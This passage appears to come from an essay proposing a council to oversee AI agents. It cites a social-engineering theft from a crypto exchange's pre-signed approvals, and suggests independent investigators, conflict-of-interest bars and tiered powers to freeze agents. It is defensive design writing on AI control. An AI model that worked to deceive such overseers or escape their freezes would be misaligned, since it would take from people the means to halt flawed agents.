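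Attackers can also deceive several key holders at once. On April 1, thieves took about $285 million from Drift, a cryptocurrency exchange, in 12 minutes. Travers Smith explains that they had posed as a trading firm, met Drift's contributors at conferences and deposited over $1 million of their own to gain trust. They then obtained approvals that Drift's security council had signed in advance. Requiring more signatures helps little if the same deception fools all the signers, so a council for agents would need members who investigate separately.

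Council members might also be rivals of the company whose agent they are judging. *AgentCity* (2026) proposes barring adjudicators who have their own agents in the same job and limiting how often each adjudicator can act. A council could adopt similar limits. It could also let any one member freeze an agent for an hour but require several members to sign off on a longer freeze. The council could then respond quickly to a spreading flaw, while a mistaken or malicious member could interrupt a lawful group's agents only briefly.
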